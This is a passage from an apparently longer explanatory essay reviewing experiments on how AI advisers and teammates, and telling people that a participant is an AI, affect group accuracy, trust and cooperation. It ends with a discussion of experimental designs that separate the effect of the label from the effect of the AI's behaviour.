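Another possible reason is diffusion of responsibility among the members. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. But a person can also share responsibility with a machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students used the flight simulator alone, about half of them with the automated aid. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students who felt more strongly that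 the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. If people already leave the monitoring to the machine, adding a colleague may change little, which would fit the results for crews of two.

Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision. For correct decisions, people who had worked alone took about 55% of the credit and gave the AI 45%. Group members took about 34%, gave the AI 32% and gave the rest to their teammates, so the AI's share shrank less than their own. For wrong decisions, each person took a smaller share of the blame in groups, roughly in line with the larger number of parties. People in groups therefore felt less responsible for their mistakes. But they divided the blame after learning the right answers, so we can't tell whether they felt that way while deciding or whether it made them check less.

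### Early and late advice

Groups may also reason together less once they have the machine's answer. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received an algorithm's advice early made better decisions because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into working out together which factors drove the outcome. The second experiment varied the algorithm's quality, and early advice from a poor algorithm made teams perform worse.

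Suppose a shop's buying team receives a sales forecast at the start of its meeting. A good forecast saves the team an hour. But if the forecast leaves out a rival shop's recent closure, the team may not notice, because nobody has discussed what drives sales. The team also learns less about its own business, which could matter the next time the forecast is wrong.

Early help from a machine doesn't always reduce discussion. In *It depends on the timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), 47 teams of four met by video call and ranked five new energy drinks by likely profit. The relevant facts were spread among the members. A chatbot gave every team the same three important facts, starting either at the beginning of the 15-minute discussion or halfway through.

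Teams that received the facts early scored 8.2 out of 12 on average, and the others scored 6.5. During the first half of the discussion, the teams with the chatbot also scored higher on a software measure of analytical language (30.3 against 22.6). Afterwards, the teams with early help rated their teammates' information as more valuable. Yan and Gurkan think the chatbot set an example that led members to share more of what they knew.

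The paper's main test result contains an error, because the statistic is far too large for the reported probability. Judging by the scores, a difference this big would arise by chance roughly one time in 40. Some of the benefit may also have come from having more time to use the facts. The measure of analytical language is based on word choice, so it is only a rough guide to how well people reasoned.

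The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because the machines gave teams different kinds of input. The algorithm in the INSEAD experiments gave teams an answer that they could adopt without much discussion. The chatbot, which the researchers operated behind the scenes, gave only facts, which the teams still had to interpret. An experiment could test this explanation by giving some teams early facts and others an early recommendation on the same task.

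### An AI that holds some of the facts

A hidden-profile task, in which members must pool their facts to find the best option, gives an AI more scope to help. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, asked 81 teams of students in Germany to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided these facts among each team's members so that most students would at first prefer one of the worse candidates.

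Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had all the facts. The remaining teams had two people and a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not say how much information it had.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people and Alex with all the facts | Two people and Alex with partial facts |
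|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Share of the unshared facts that the team mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted Alex's recommendation | n/a | 79% | 41% |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

When Alex had all the facts, it recommended the best candidate, and most teams took its advice even when none of their members had preferred that candidate beforehand. But 9 of the 28 teams chose someone worse. Those teams under-relied on Alex's advice, but we can't tell whether this was algorithm aversion because there were no teams with an equally well-informed human adviser for comparison.

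Alex had only some of the facts and recommended one of the worse candidates, as a person with the same facts probably would have. Most teams rejected its recommendation, but only 8 of the 28 found the best of the four candidates, which is close to what guessing would achieve. A team could reject Alex's choice and still pick another bad one, so counting only how often people follow wrong advice would make these teams look successful. To find the best candidate, they needed Alex's facts more than its recommendation.

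They devoted about three times as much discussion to the facts that only Alex held as the all-human teams did to the same facts from a third person. They also questioned Alex's answers more often than the teams with the fully informed version did. Yet they mostly chose a candidate that one of them had preferred at the start. In all eight teams that chose the best candidate, at least one member had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

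Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrusted facts that nobody else could confirm. Trust in Alex was higher (3.47 against 3.21 on a five-point scale) when it had all the facts, each of which at least one person in the team also knew. This explanation is plausible, but Alex also gave worse recommendations when it had only some of the facts, and people may have trusted it less for that reason. The experiment changed the facts and the recommendation together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

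Replacing the third person with a chatbot that held the same facts left the success rate almost unchanged, so the results give no sign that groups use a chatbot's facts less well than a person's. But the all-human teams did so badly that the teams with a chatbot could hardly have done worse.

Bringing more facts into the discussion may not be enough. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a host city for an international sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, some had an extra person as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as facilitator. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities, but made sure everyone contributed and kept track of the pros and cons.

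Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. All five members contributed at least one fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. The AI may have prompted quiet members more readily than human facilitators did. It addressed an individual by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% of theirs. But 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no help, a difference that chance could explain.

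Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members had mentioned. On this tally, 63% of the groups with the AI would have chosen the best city, so a lack of facts can't explain most of their mistakes. Facts about the city that had looked best to each member at the start influenced the choice nearly twice as much as facts about the city that was really best.

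Zercher's most successful teams had an adviser that had every fact and also recommended a candidate. The same kind of adviser would probably do the most harm if it were wrong, because it could persuade people to abandon their first choices. The experiment didn't test this, since the fully informed adviser always had the right answer. Alsobay's facilitator gave no opinion, which made it safer, but the groups kept their first impressions.

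### Several AI advisers at once

A person can also consult a group of machines, for example by asking several chatbots the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba studied this with 348 people, who each worked alone to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Participants gave an answer, saw the predictions of one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each prediction.

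People who consulted three AIs were more accurate than those who consulted one, but five gave no further improvement. The AIs in this experiment had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, five should have helped more than three. For example, if each adviser is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. People are also not very good at combining advice, and often do worse than they would by taking the majority view.

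People over-relied on the AIs most when the AIs largely agreed. Trusting a unanimous panel is often sensible, since three independent advisers who agree would be right about 93% of the time. But agreement is weaker evidence when advisers tend to make the same errors. Someone who gets the same wrong answer to a tax question from three chatbots may feel that she has checked it, even if all three learned it from the same out-of-date web page.

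A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wider disagreement confused people, and they became worse at judging when to rely on the advice. Like the AI devil's advocate described earlier, a machine that always disagrees could put people off correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba also presented some of the three-AI panels in a more human style. People found these panels more useful in some tasks, but on average they did not conform to them more than to the plainer ones. Participants knew throughout that their advisers were AIs, and might have responded differently if they had believed the advisers were human.

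## What does telling a group that a participant is an AI do?

When people learn that a participant is an AI, they tend to trust it less, cooperate with it less and offer it a smaller share when dividing something. It is much less clear whether knowing makes a group's answers more accurate. The group experiments above varied what information the AI had, when it spoke and how many AIs there were, but not whether the members knew that it was an AI.

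The effect of disclosure also depends on what the group would otherwise be told. People who are told nothing make their own guesses about whether a member is an AI, so saying nothing is not the same as falsely claiming that the member is human. An experiment that compares an AI label with a human label measures the effect of being known as an AI instead of being taken for a person. An organisation deciding whether to announce its chatbot mostly needs a comparison between an AI label and no label.

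### Three ways disclosure could change judgement

Disclosure could change how competent the participant seems. People may expect an AI to be good at calculation and poor at personal or moral questions. If so, a group told that a participant is an AI would give more weight to the AI's cost estimates and less to its view on whether to dismiss an employee, as Qin's meta-analysis would predict. On calculations, the group would reject fewer of the AI's right answers but also follow more of its wrong ones, and on personal questions it would do the reverse.

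Some evidence supports this prediction. In *A race to belief* (2025), participants chose between AI and human informants, and the researchers modelled each choice as a build-up of evidence towards one or the other. Evidence built up quickly in favour of the AI on factual questions and more slowly in favour of the human on social questions. Participants started close to neutral, so they do not seem to have had a general prejudice either way. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) also reports that people trusted an AI partner more than a human one before a calculation task.

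People also seem to expect AI opponents to reason well. *Human Trust of AI Agents*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to, they all pick zero. People picked lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them picked zero.

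Disclosure could also make it easier to contradict the AI by reducing social pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with others because they think the others know better, from normative conformity, in which they do so to be accepted and avoid friction. Few people worry about offending a machine, so disclosure should weaken normative conformity. In the research they review, people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple visual tasks. Informational conformity to robots was stronger on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions, and a more human appearance could increase normative conformity.

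But social pressure also makes people listen to each other, keep promises and share fairly. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. A committee that learns its third member is an AI may find it easier to reject its bad proposals, but also to ignore its good ones. If so, disclosure would lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance, whatever the topic.

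Disclosure could also change who feels responsible for checking, but the direction is hard to predict. A panel reviewing a building's safety report might learn that the member who went through the figures was software. If the panel's members think that only people can answer for a decision, they may check the figures more carefully than they would a colleague's. If they think of the AI as the checker, they may check less, like the students in Skitka's simulator who felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility.

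The evidence on responsibility comes mostly from what people say. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students discussed how an AI might help their project teams. Some thought it could challenge people's ideas with less baggage than a teammate. One linked its limited authority to its inability to take responsibility for its suggestions. These comments suggest that an AI would have less influence if the group knew it was an AI, but they don't show whether the students would check its work.

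### Dividing money with players labelled as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people treat a group member they believe to be an AI. They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of three, and their analysis covers 2,234 participants from 776 groups. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own labels, so those labelled AI had no reason to start out playing differently. The differences in earnings came from how the others reacted to the label.

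In each round, the group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Players could not talk, and proposed divisions by moving around a grid in which each cell represented one division. Any two players could settle the round by holding the same cell for ten seconds, and a player outside the agreement earned nothing. Each point's value fell steadily from 25.5p to zero as time passed. Groups played ten rounds with the same partners and labels, and each player received a bonus based on one round chosen at random.

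The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels. The opening offers are from players who faced one opponent of each kind.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled Human |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.725 | £0.879 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.873 | £0.996 |
| Opening offer from an opponent labelled Human (points) | 2.39 | 3.33 |
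| Opening offer from an opponent labelled AI (points) | 2.58 | 3.23 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Only 29% of the gap came from being left out of agreements, and the rest came from earning less in the agreements they joined. Even when all three players agreed on the division, those labelled AI earned about 12p less per round. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mostly because the other players left them out. A rule guaranteeing that an AI delegate is included might therefore do little for the person it represents.

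The bias appeared in the opening offers. An equal split would have given each player 4 points. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind kept about 6.3 points for themselves and offered 3.3 to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labelled AI made almost the same offers, as we would expect, because they did not know about their label.

The gap was larger when the AI label was in the minority, at 22p per round in groups with one AI label and 12p in groups with two. A deal needed only two players, so in groups with one AI label the two players labelled Human could make a deal without the third. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind made 63% of their two-player deals with the opponent labelled Human. The comparison between the two kinds of group was exploratory, but it suggests that a lone AI on a committee may fare worse than one of several.

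The labels seem to have changed how earnings were divided among players more than the total, which hardly varied. Players averaged £0.805 per round in groups where everyone was labelled Human and £0.768 where everyone was labelled AI. The mixed groups must have averaged about £0.80, since the two labels were about equally common in them.

Some participants read that their group might include independent AI agents. Others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, in which case a real person would lose money if the AI got a bad deal. The gap between the labels was 16.0p for independent agents and 14.8p for delegates, so there was no clear sign that people treated delegates better. But the estimate is imprecise, so acting for a person could have reduced the gap by up to about half. Godazgar and colleagues cite other bargaining research in which people treated an AI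 better when they understood that a human would receive its earnings.

The game doesn't show why people offered less. They may have thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. The experiment probably also overstates the effect of a label that people barely notice, because the researchers excluded participants who could not identify their opponents' labels. About 9% of those who remained said afterwards that they had doubted the AI players were really AI. The analysis included only 2,234 of the 3,249 people who joined a group, and more people may have dropped out under one label than the other.

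### Games with disclosed and concealed use of ChatGPT

Every player in the bargaining experiment was labelled, so it can't show what happens when the use of AI isn't disclosed. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), a University of Konstanz study, compared disclosure with no disclosure among 2,905 people in five two-player games. In each interaction, ChatGPT could make decisions for one participant, who still received the money, as in the delegate version of the bargaining game.

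In some conditions, participants whose partner could delegate to ChatGPT made two decisions, one in case the partner was deciding personally and one in case ChatGPT was. In others, the partner could delegate secretly, and participants made a single decision without knowing which of the two was deciding.

The games measure different kinds of cooperation. In the trust game, one player can send money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates, and badly if they don't. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they choose the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and the other can reject the offer, leaving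 both with nothing.

| Decision | Partner decides personally | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned in the trust game (out of 6 units) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10 units) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

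People treated the partner worse in every game when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding. Neither previous experience with ChatGPT nor the option to personalise its decisions with answers about their own character significantly reduced the difference. When people did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human, although they expected others to often delegate to ChatGPT.

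The design may exaggerate the negative effect of disclosure. People who answer for a human and for ChatGPT back to back may assume that their answers should differ. Someone who only learns that her partner is using ChatGPT has no such contrast in front of her. The bargaining experiment avoided this problem by giving each opponent one label throughout, and it found a similar bias.

ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the ultimatum game it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. These decisions raised expected average payoffs in those three games. The AI label worked in the opposite direction, as people cooperated less with ChatGPT even though it was more cooperative than a human partner.

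In the coordination game, however, people had reason to be wary, because ChatGPT rarely chose the planet that most people chose. The lower offers in the ultimatum game may also have been reasonable predictions, since ChatGPT accepted less. But participants said that they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). This suggests that they felt less obligation and also expected different behaviour.

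People seem to have anticipated the penalty, since they delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do it secretly and 38% when the other player would know. Secret delegation was also fairly hard to detect. A separate group of 647 raters did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. They did better in most games when they could also read the reasons that ChatGPT and the participants had written, which suggests that an AI would be easier to detect in a discussion than in a game where players only make moves.

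This version of ChatGPT dates from early 2023. Participants received no feedback between games, so they had no chance to learn how it behaved.

### Bots that pass as human in repeated games

Before language models were common, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against either another person or a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. They gave about half of the participants false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot.

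The bot was better at getting people to cooperate. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with a bot and 41% with a human, counting both true and false labels. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. If we assume that this penalty was the same for real bots and real humans, the averages imply roughly these cooperation rates:

| | Believed partner was human | Believed partner was a bot |
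|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 46% | 36% |
| Partner was a bot | 51% | 41% |

The bot did best when people thought it was human. When they knew it was a bot, it did worse than a human whom people knew to be human, although its play was better at sustaining cooperation. Cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds, however, and by the end the openly identified bot had caught up.

The label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third. People may have given the bot a chance at first and then responded less generously to whatever it did.

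A label can also change the AI's behaviour. S++ lowers its expectations when its partner fails to cooperate, and then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People defected more against the openly identified bots, so those bots' expectations fell further than those of the bots passing as human. People's distrust may therefore have made the labelled bots worse partners, which in turn reinforced the distrust. A language model in a committee could react similarly, for instance by offering fewer objections after members have dismissed several.

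The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people tend to do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants cooperated no more than those who had not read this advice.

### Learning which partners to trust

People can only learn that AIs make good partners if they know which partners are AIs. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), participants exchanged messages in small groups of people and language-model bots, then chose whom to play with. The bots were more trustworthy than the people, and their messages were distinguishable from people's. But when participants weren't told which players were bots, they did not choose the bots more often, and they attributed the bots' good behaviour to human players. When they were told, they chose the bots less often at first,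 but they could learn how each kind of partner behaved, and over time they came to prefer the bots.

Disclosure therefore has a drawback at the start and a possible benefit later. Suppose a charity adds an AI to its grants committee under a human-sounding name, and the AI reliably spots mistakes in budgets. The other members may conclude that new colleagues are good with budgets and trust the next human newcomer too much. If they know it is an AI, they may ignore it in the first few meetings and then learn to consult it about budgets.

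The 2019 experiment is hard to reconcile with this, since people did not get over their bias in 50 rounds with a bot that played well. One possible reason is that each person had a single partner and nobody to compare it with, whereas Jiang's participants could choose among several. The bias also did not fade over the ten rounds of the bargaining game, but the supposed AIs there were people, so the other players could not discover any good behaviour specific to AIs.

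The AI's behavior seems to matter too. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which language-model agents overcame the penalty if they acted fairly, but not if they acted selfishly or altruistically. In a study by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), participants received only anonymous feedback about their whole group. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether a partner was labeled human or AI. A label probably matters most when members can see who contributed what, as they can in a committee meeting.

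### AI labels on persuasive messages

Labels have much less effect on how much a written argument changes people's minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

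On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved about 1 point less than those who saw the human label, and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label. Chance could explain both differences. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Most participants believed the labels. When the researchers excluded those who did not, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, which was close to statistical significance. The margin of error extends to 3.7 points, more than a third of the messages' average effect, so a moderate penalty remains possible. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, although the paper's abstract lists age among the characteristics that made no difference.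 The comparison with no label is more reassuring for anyone considering disclosure, because the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than about 1.7 points.

Without a label, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The Konstanz participants treated an unknown partner much like a human one, so this uncertainty may affect what people do less than what they tell researchers.

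Other research on labels has mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, describes a controlled experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another study, learning that an AI had written advice made people rate its author as less competent, but they were just as willing to follow or share the advice. Labels may affect people's opinion of the author more than their use of the advice.

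Unlike a group member, someone reading a message alone doesn't have to disagree with anyone face to face or share anything with the author, so labeling the author as an AI removes little social pressure. This may be why labels mattered in the bargaining and trust games but hardly at all for persuasion. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may be equally convincing from any source. Disclosure would probably reduce persuasiveness more if the AI appealed to personal experience.

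### Why an AI team and a human team are hard to compare

Many researchers compare teams that include an AI with all-human teams, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the AI's behaviour. By the rough estimates above, the bot's play in the 2019 experiment increased cooperation by about five percentage points, and the label reduced it by about ten. A researcher who compared openly identified bots with openly identified humans would have found 41% cooperation against 46%, and might have wrongly concluded that the bot was a worse partner.

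Nia Nixon and colleagues made such a comparison in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). Scott Graffius describes the experiment and its weaknesses in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, playing a character called Clever Lamarr.

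The AI talked more than anybody else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students on its teams responded to each other less than students on all-human teams, and reported less belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued the students felt.

These results could have several causes. The students may have reacted to the idea of having an AI on the team, though Graffius does not mention whether they knew which member it was. They may have reacted to its long-winded messages, and a talkative student with little to add might have had the same effect. Each student on an AI team also had one other human to talk to instead of two, which could change how people respond to each other even if the AI did nothing. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so it is unclear whether its dominance made the students feel less valued. Announcing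 or hiding the AI would address only the first of these causes.

Similar doubts apply to studies that found changes in how much people talk. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that people communicated less in teams where an AI held one of the pilots' roles than in human-only teams, and that this may have contributed to lower performance. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a large comparison of human–AI and human–human teams, argues that AI partners don't need the rapport-building that human partners do. According to a United Nations University summary of the study, the human–AI teams sent 137% more messages but 23% fewer social ones, and the two kinds of team produced similar numbers of advertisements.

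People may have sent fewer social messages because they knew their partner was a machine, or because the machine gave them little reason to chat. If the label was the reason, they would have been just as businesslike with a human they believed to be an AI.

### Cooperation and accuracy

The bargaining and trust games do not test whether disclosure makes groups more accurate. There is no correct way to divide 12 points, and a partner's earnings depend on how the others treat it. A group that has to find the right diagnosis or choose the best candidate needs to use what the AI gets right and reject what it gets wrong. People could easily offer an AI an unfair share of the money and still trust its arithmetic. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, although those participants made estimates alone and had nothing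 to divide.

None of the experiments above tested whether telling a group that a member is an AI changes how often it finds a correct answer. Such an experiment may exist, but the closest group studies varied something else. For example, *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines teams with AI members whom the others do not detect.

The AI's behaviour can matter in tasks with right answers. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the correct candidate without help, and 26 of 46 (57%) did so when a language model facilitated the discussion. The result was the same whether the model facilitated at the group or individual level. Group-level facilitation brought out more facts about the correct candidate, but individual-level facilitation was better at helping groups with less complete information make the right choice.

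Groups with Alsobay's AI facilitator, by contrast, shared more facts but did not make better decisions. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how the groups regarded their facilitator. But both studies compared groups with and without the AI, and that comparison cannot separate the effect of the groups' attitudes from the effect of what the facilitator did.

Even if disclosure reliably made groups trust an AI less, its effect on their accuracy would depend on how good the AI is. Disclosure would help more if it made people warier only of the kinds of advice that AIs often get wrong, but the group would need to know which kinds those are.

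## How can an experiment separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the AI?

Researchers can separate the two effects by independently varying whether a group member is a human or an AI and which of the two they tell the group it is. *AI can help people feel heard* reports that AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but that people felt less heard when they realised a message came from an AI. If the researchers had compared only messages labelled as AI with messages labelled as human, the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

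### Four kinds of group

Suppose that groups of three people answer yes/no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, with a fourth member who joins by text chat. The fourth member is a person in half of the groups and an AI in the other half. Within each half, the researchers tell randomly chosen groups that the member is a person and tell the rest that it is an AI. This two-by-two factorial design has four combinations, called cells. The table gives invented figures for the share of questions that groups in each cell answer correctly.

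| | Group hears "human" | Group hears "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The member is a person | 78% | 76% |
| The member is an AI | 81.5% | 75% |

Each comparison between two cells answers a different question.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI called an AI, against AI called human | −6.5 points | Label effect when the member is an AI |
| Person called an AI, against person called human | −2 points | Label effect when the member is a person |
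| AI called human, against person called human | +3.5 points | Behaviour effect under the "human" label |
| AI called an AI, against person called an AI | −1 point | Behaviour effect under the "AI" label |
| AI called an AI, against person called human | −3 points | Both effects together |

Studies that compare teams containing an openly announced AI with all-human teams make only the last comparison. Here, that comparison would not show the 3.5 points that the AI's behaviour added, because the announcement took away 6.5.

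The AI label also had a larger negative effect when the participant was the AI than when it was a person. The difference between these two label effects, 4.5 points, is called the interaction. It might arise, for example, if groups more often ask a participant labeled as an AI to justify its answers, and a person handles such questions better than the AI does.

Not every decision requires all four cells. An organisation that already uses an AI and only wants to know whether to announce it can use the bottom row alone. One that is choosing between an AI and a person also has to compare the rows. The bargaining experiment filled only the top row, because people made every decision in it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such designs can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source.

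An experiment can also make the fourth member an AI in every group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the study by Mutzner and colleagues in which the label made no difference, put three people in a group with a bot described as either human or AI. The bot always contributed to the common pot, never contributed, or contributed depending on what the others did, so there were six combinations of label and strategy. This design compares different AI behaviors, which may be more useful to a company designing its own AI than comparing an AI with an unspecified human.

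Each group should hear only one label. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that nobody can "un-know" that a partner is a machine, so a group can't work under disclosure first and concealment afterwards. A group could work under concealment first, but it would have had practice by the time it learned the truth, and any improvement might come from the practice.

### Which groups the researchers have to mislead

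In two of the four cells, researchers must give participants false information, saying that an AI is human in one and that a human is an AI in the other. The 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment used all four cells. Researchers told 180 of the 698 participants that their human partner was a bot, and 160 that their bot partner was human.

Researchers can avoid some false labelling by telling the group nothing about the member instead of calling it "human". This is also closer to real concealment, because an organisation that conceals an AI usually gives it a name and says nothing more. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) used only true labels. In the study, 142 young adults rated and ranked 30 messages about vaping, 15 written by an AI and 15 tweeted by people. Of the participants, 70 saw a true label on each message and 72 saw no labels.

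Leaving out the label can also affect people's judgements. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, participants ranked comments with no disclosed source last, below those labelled as AI-written. If the budget allows, it is better to use three conditions (labelled human, labelled AI and unlabelled), as Gallegos and colleagues did with their persuasive messages.

Another honest method is to tell every participant that some groups include an AI, but this may change the effect that the researchers want to measure. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, some presented as AI-written. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A general warning could similarly make groups more sensitive to the label.

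Researchers can also influence beliefs without lying by drawing the fourth member at random from a pool and telling the group the pool's true composition. They would tell some groups that nine in ten members of their pool are AIs, and others that one in ten are. They would then compare the groups from each pool that drew an AI. The drawback is that they would need about 820 groups from the second pool to get 82 that included one.

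### Planting right and wrong advice

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, the researchers have to control when the fourth member is right. They can assign that member an answer to argue for on each question, correct on some and wrong on others, and use the same answers for the person and the AI. Half of the groups should get wrong advice on the questions where the other half get right advice. Otherwise the wrong advice might fall on the harder questions, and groups that were only struggling with those questions would seem to over-rely on advice.

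A person who knows that she is defending a wrong answer may do it badly. The researchers could instead give her and the AI the same briefing, containing a misleading fact, so that she argues sincerely. A language model might still abandon the wrong answer when somebody challenges it. The main analysis should therefore classify groups by the advice the member was meant to give, and the researchers should report how often the member stuck to it.

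With the answers fixed, the behaviour effect covers only how the member argues for them. To find out whether the AI would be right more often than the person, the researchers can also have both answer the questions alone beforehand.

The bottom row of the invented results shows why the planted errors matter. Suppose that groups that think the AI is a person follow its right advice 85% of the time and its wrong advice 50% of the time. Groups that know it is an AI follow right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 25%. Disclosure therefore raises the under-reliance rate from 15% to 25% and lowers the over-reliance rate from 50% to 25%. If the AI is right on 90% of the questions, the shares of correct decisions are:

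concealed: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 81.5%

disclosed: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 75%

If the AI is right on only half of the questions, the order reverses:

concealed: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 67.5%

disclosed: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 75%

The disclosed groups score 75% in both cases because they accept right advice as often as they reject wrong advice. The concealed groups' score rises in a straight line from 50% when all the advice is wrong to 85% when all of it is right, and reaches 75% when the AI is right about 71% of the time. Disclosure therefore makes these groups more accurate if the AI is right less often than that and less accurate if it is right more often, although it changes their reliance on the AI in the same way at every level of AI accuracy.

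Two research teams could therefore run this experiment on identical people and reach opposite conclusions because one planted errors on a tenth of the questions and the other on half. If they report both reliance rates, readers can estimate the effect of disclosure at their own system's accuracy. In a hospital whose AI is right 95% of the time, groups would get about 83% of cases right if the AI's identity was concealed and 75% if it was disclosed.

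Disclosure also improves the groups' judgement in this example. The disclosed groups follow right advice 50 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 35 points for the concealed groups. The disclosed groups still do worse than the concealed groups when the AI is right 90% of the time, because right advice is then nine times as common as wrong advice, and rejecting it does more harm than catching the wrong advice does good.

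The calculation assumes that reliance rates stay fixed, but groups that see many errors will probably grow wary. The researchers can reduce this problem by revealing the correct answers only at the end, though members may still notice some errors. Running some groups with few planted errors and others with many would show how much the rates change.

### Choosing a task with a right answer

Yes/no questions are easy to score and let each group make many decisions. But if everyone has the same information, the members have little to learn from each other. A hidden-profile task tests whether the group uses facts given only to the AI.

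Alsobay and colleagues wrote ten facts about each of three fictional cities and scored each fact +1 if it favoured the city as a host for a sporting event, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if it was neutral. They used a survey beforehand to check that people saw the facts this way. Across all the facts, the cities scored 6, 2 and 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that in each member's set the best city scored only 1 or 2, while the runner-up scored 3. The software stopped members from copying and pasting their facts into the chat, so they had to choose what to share.

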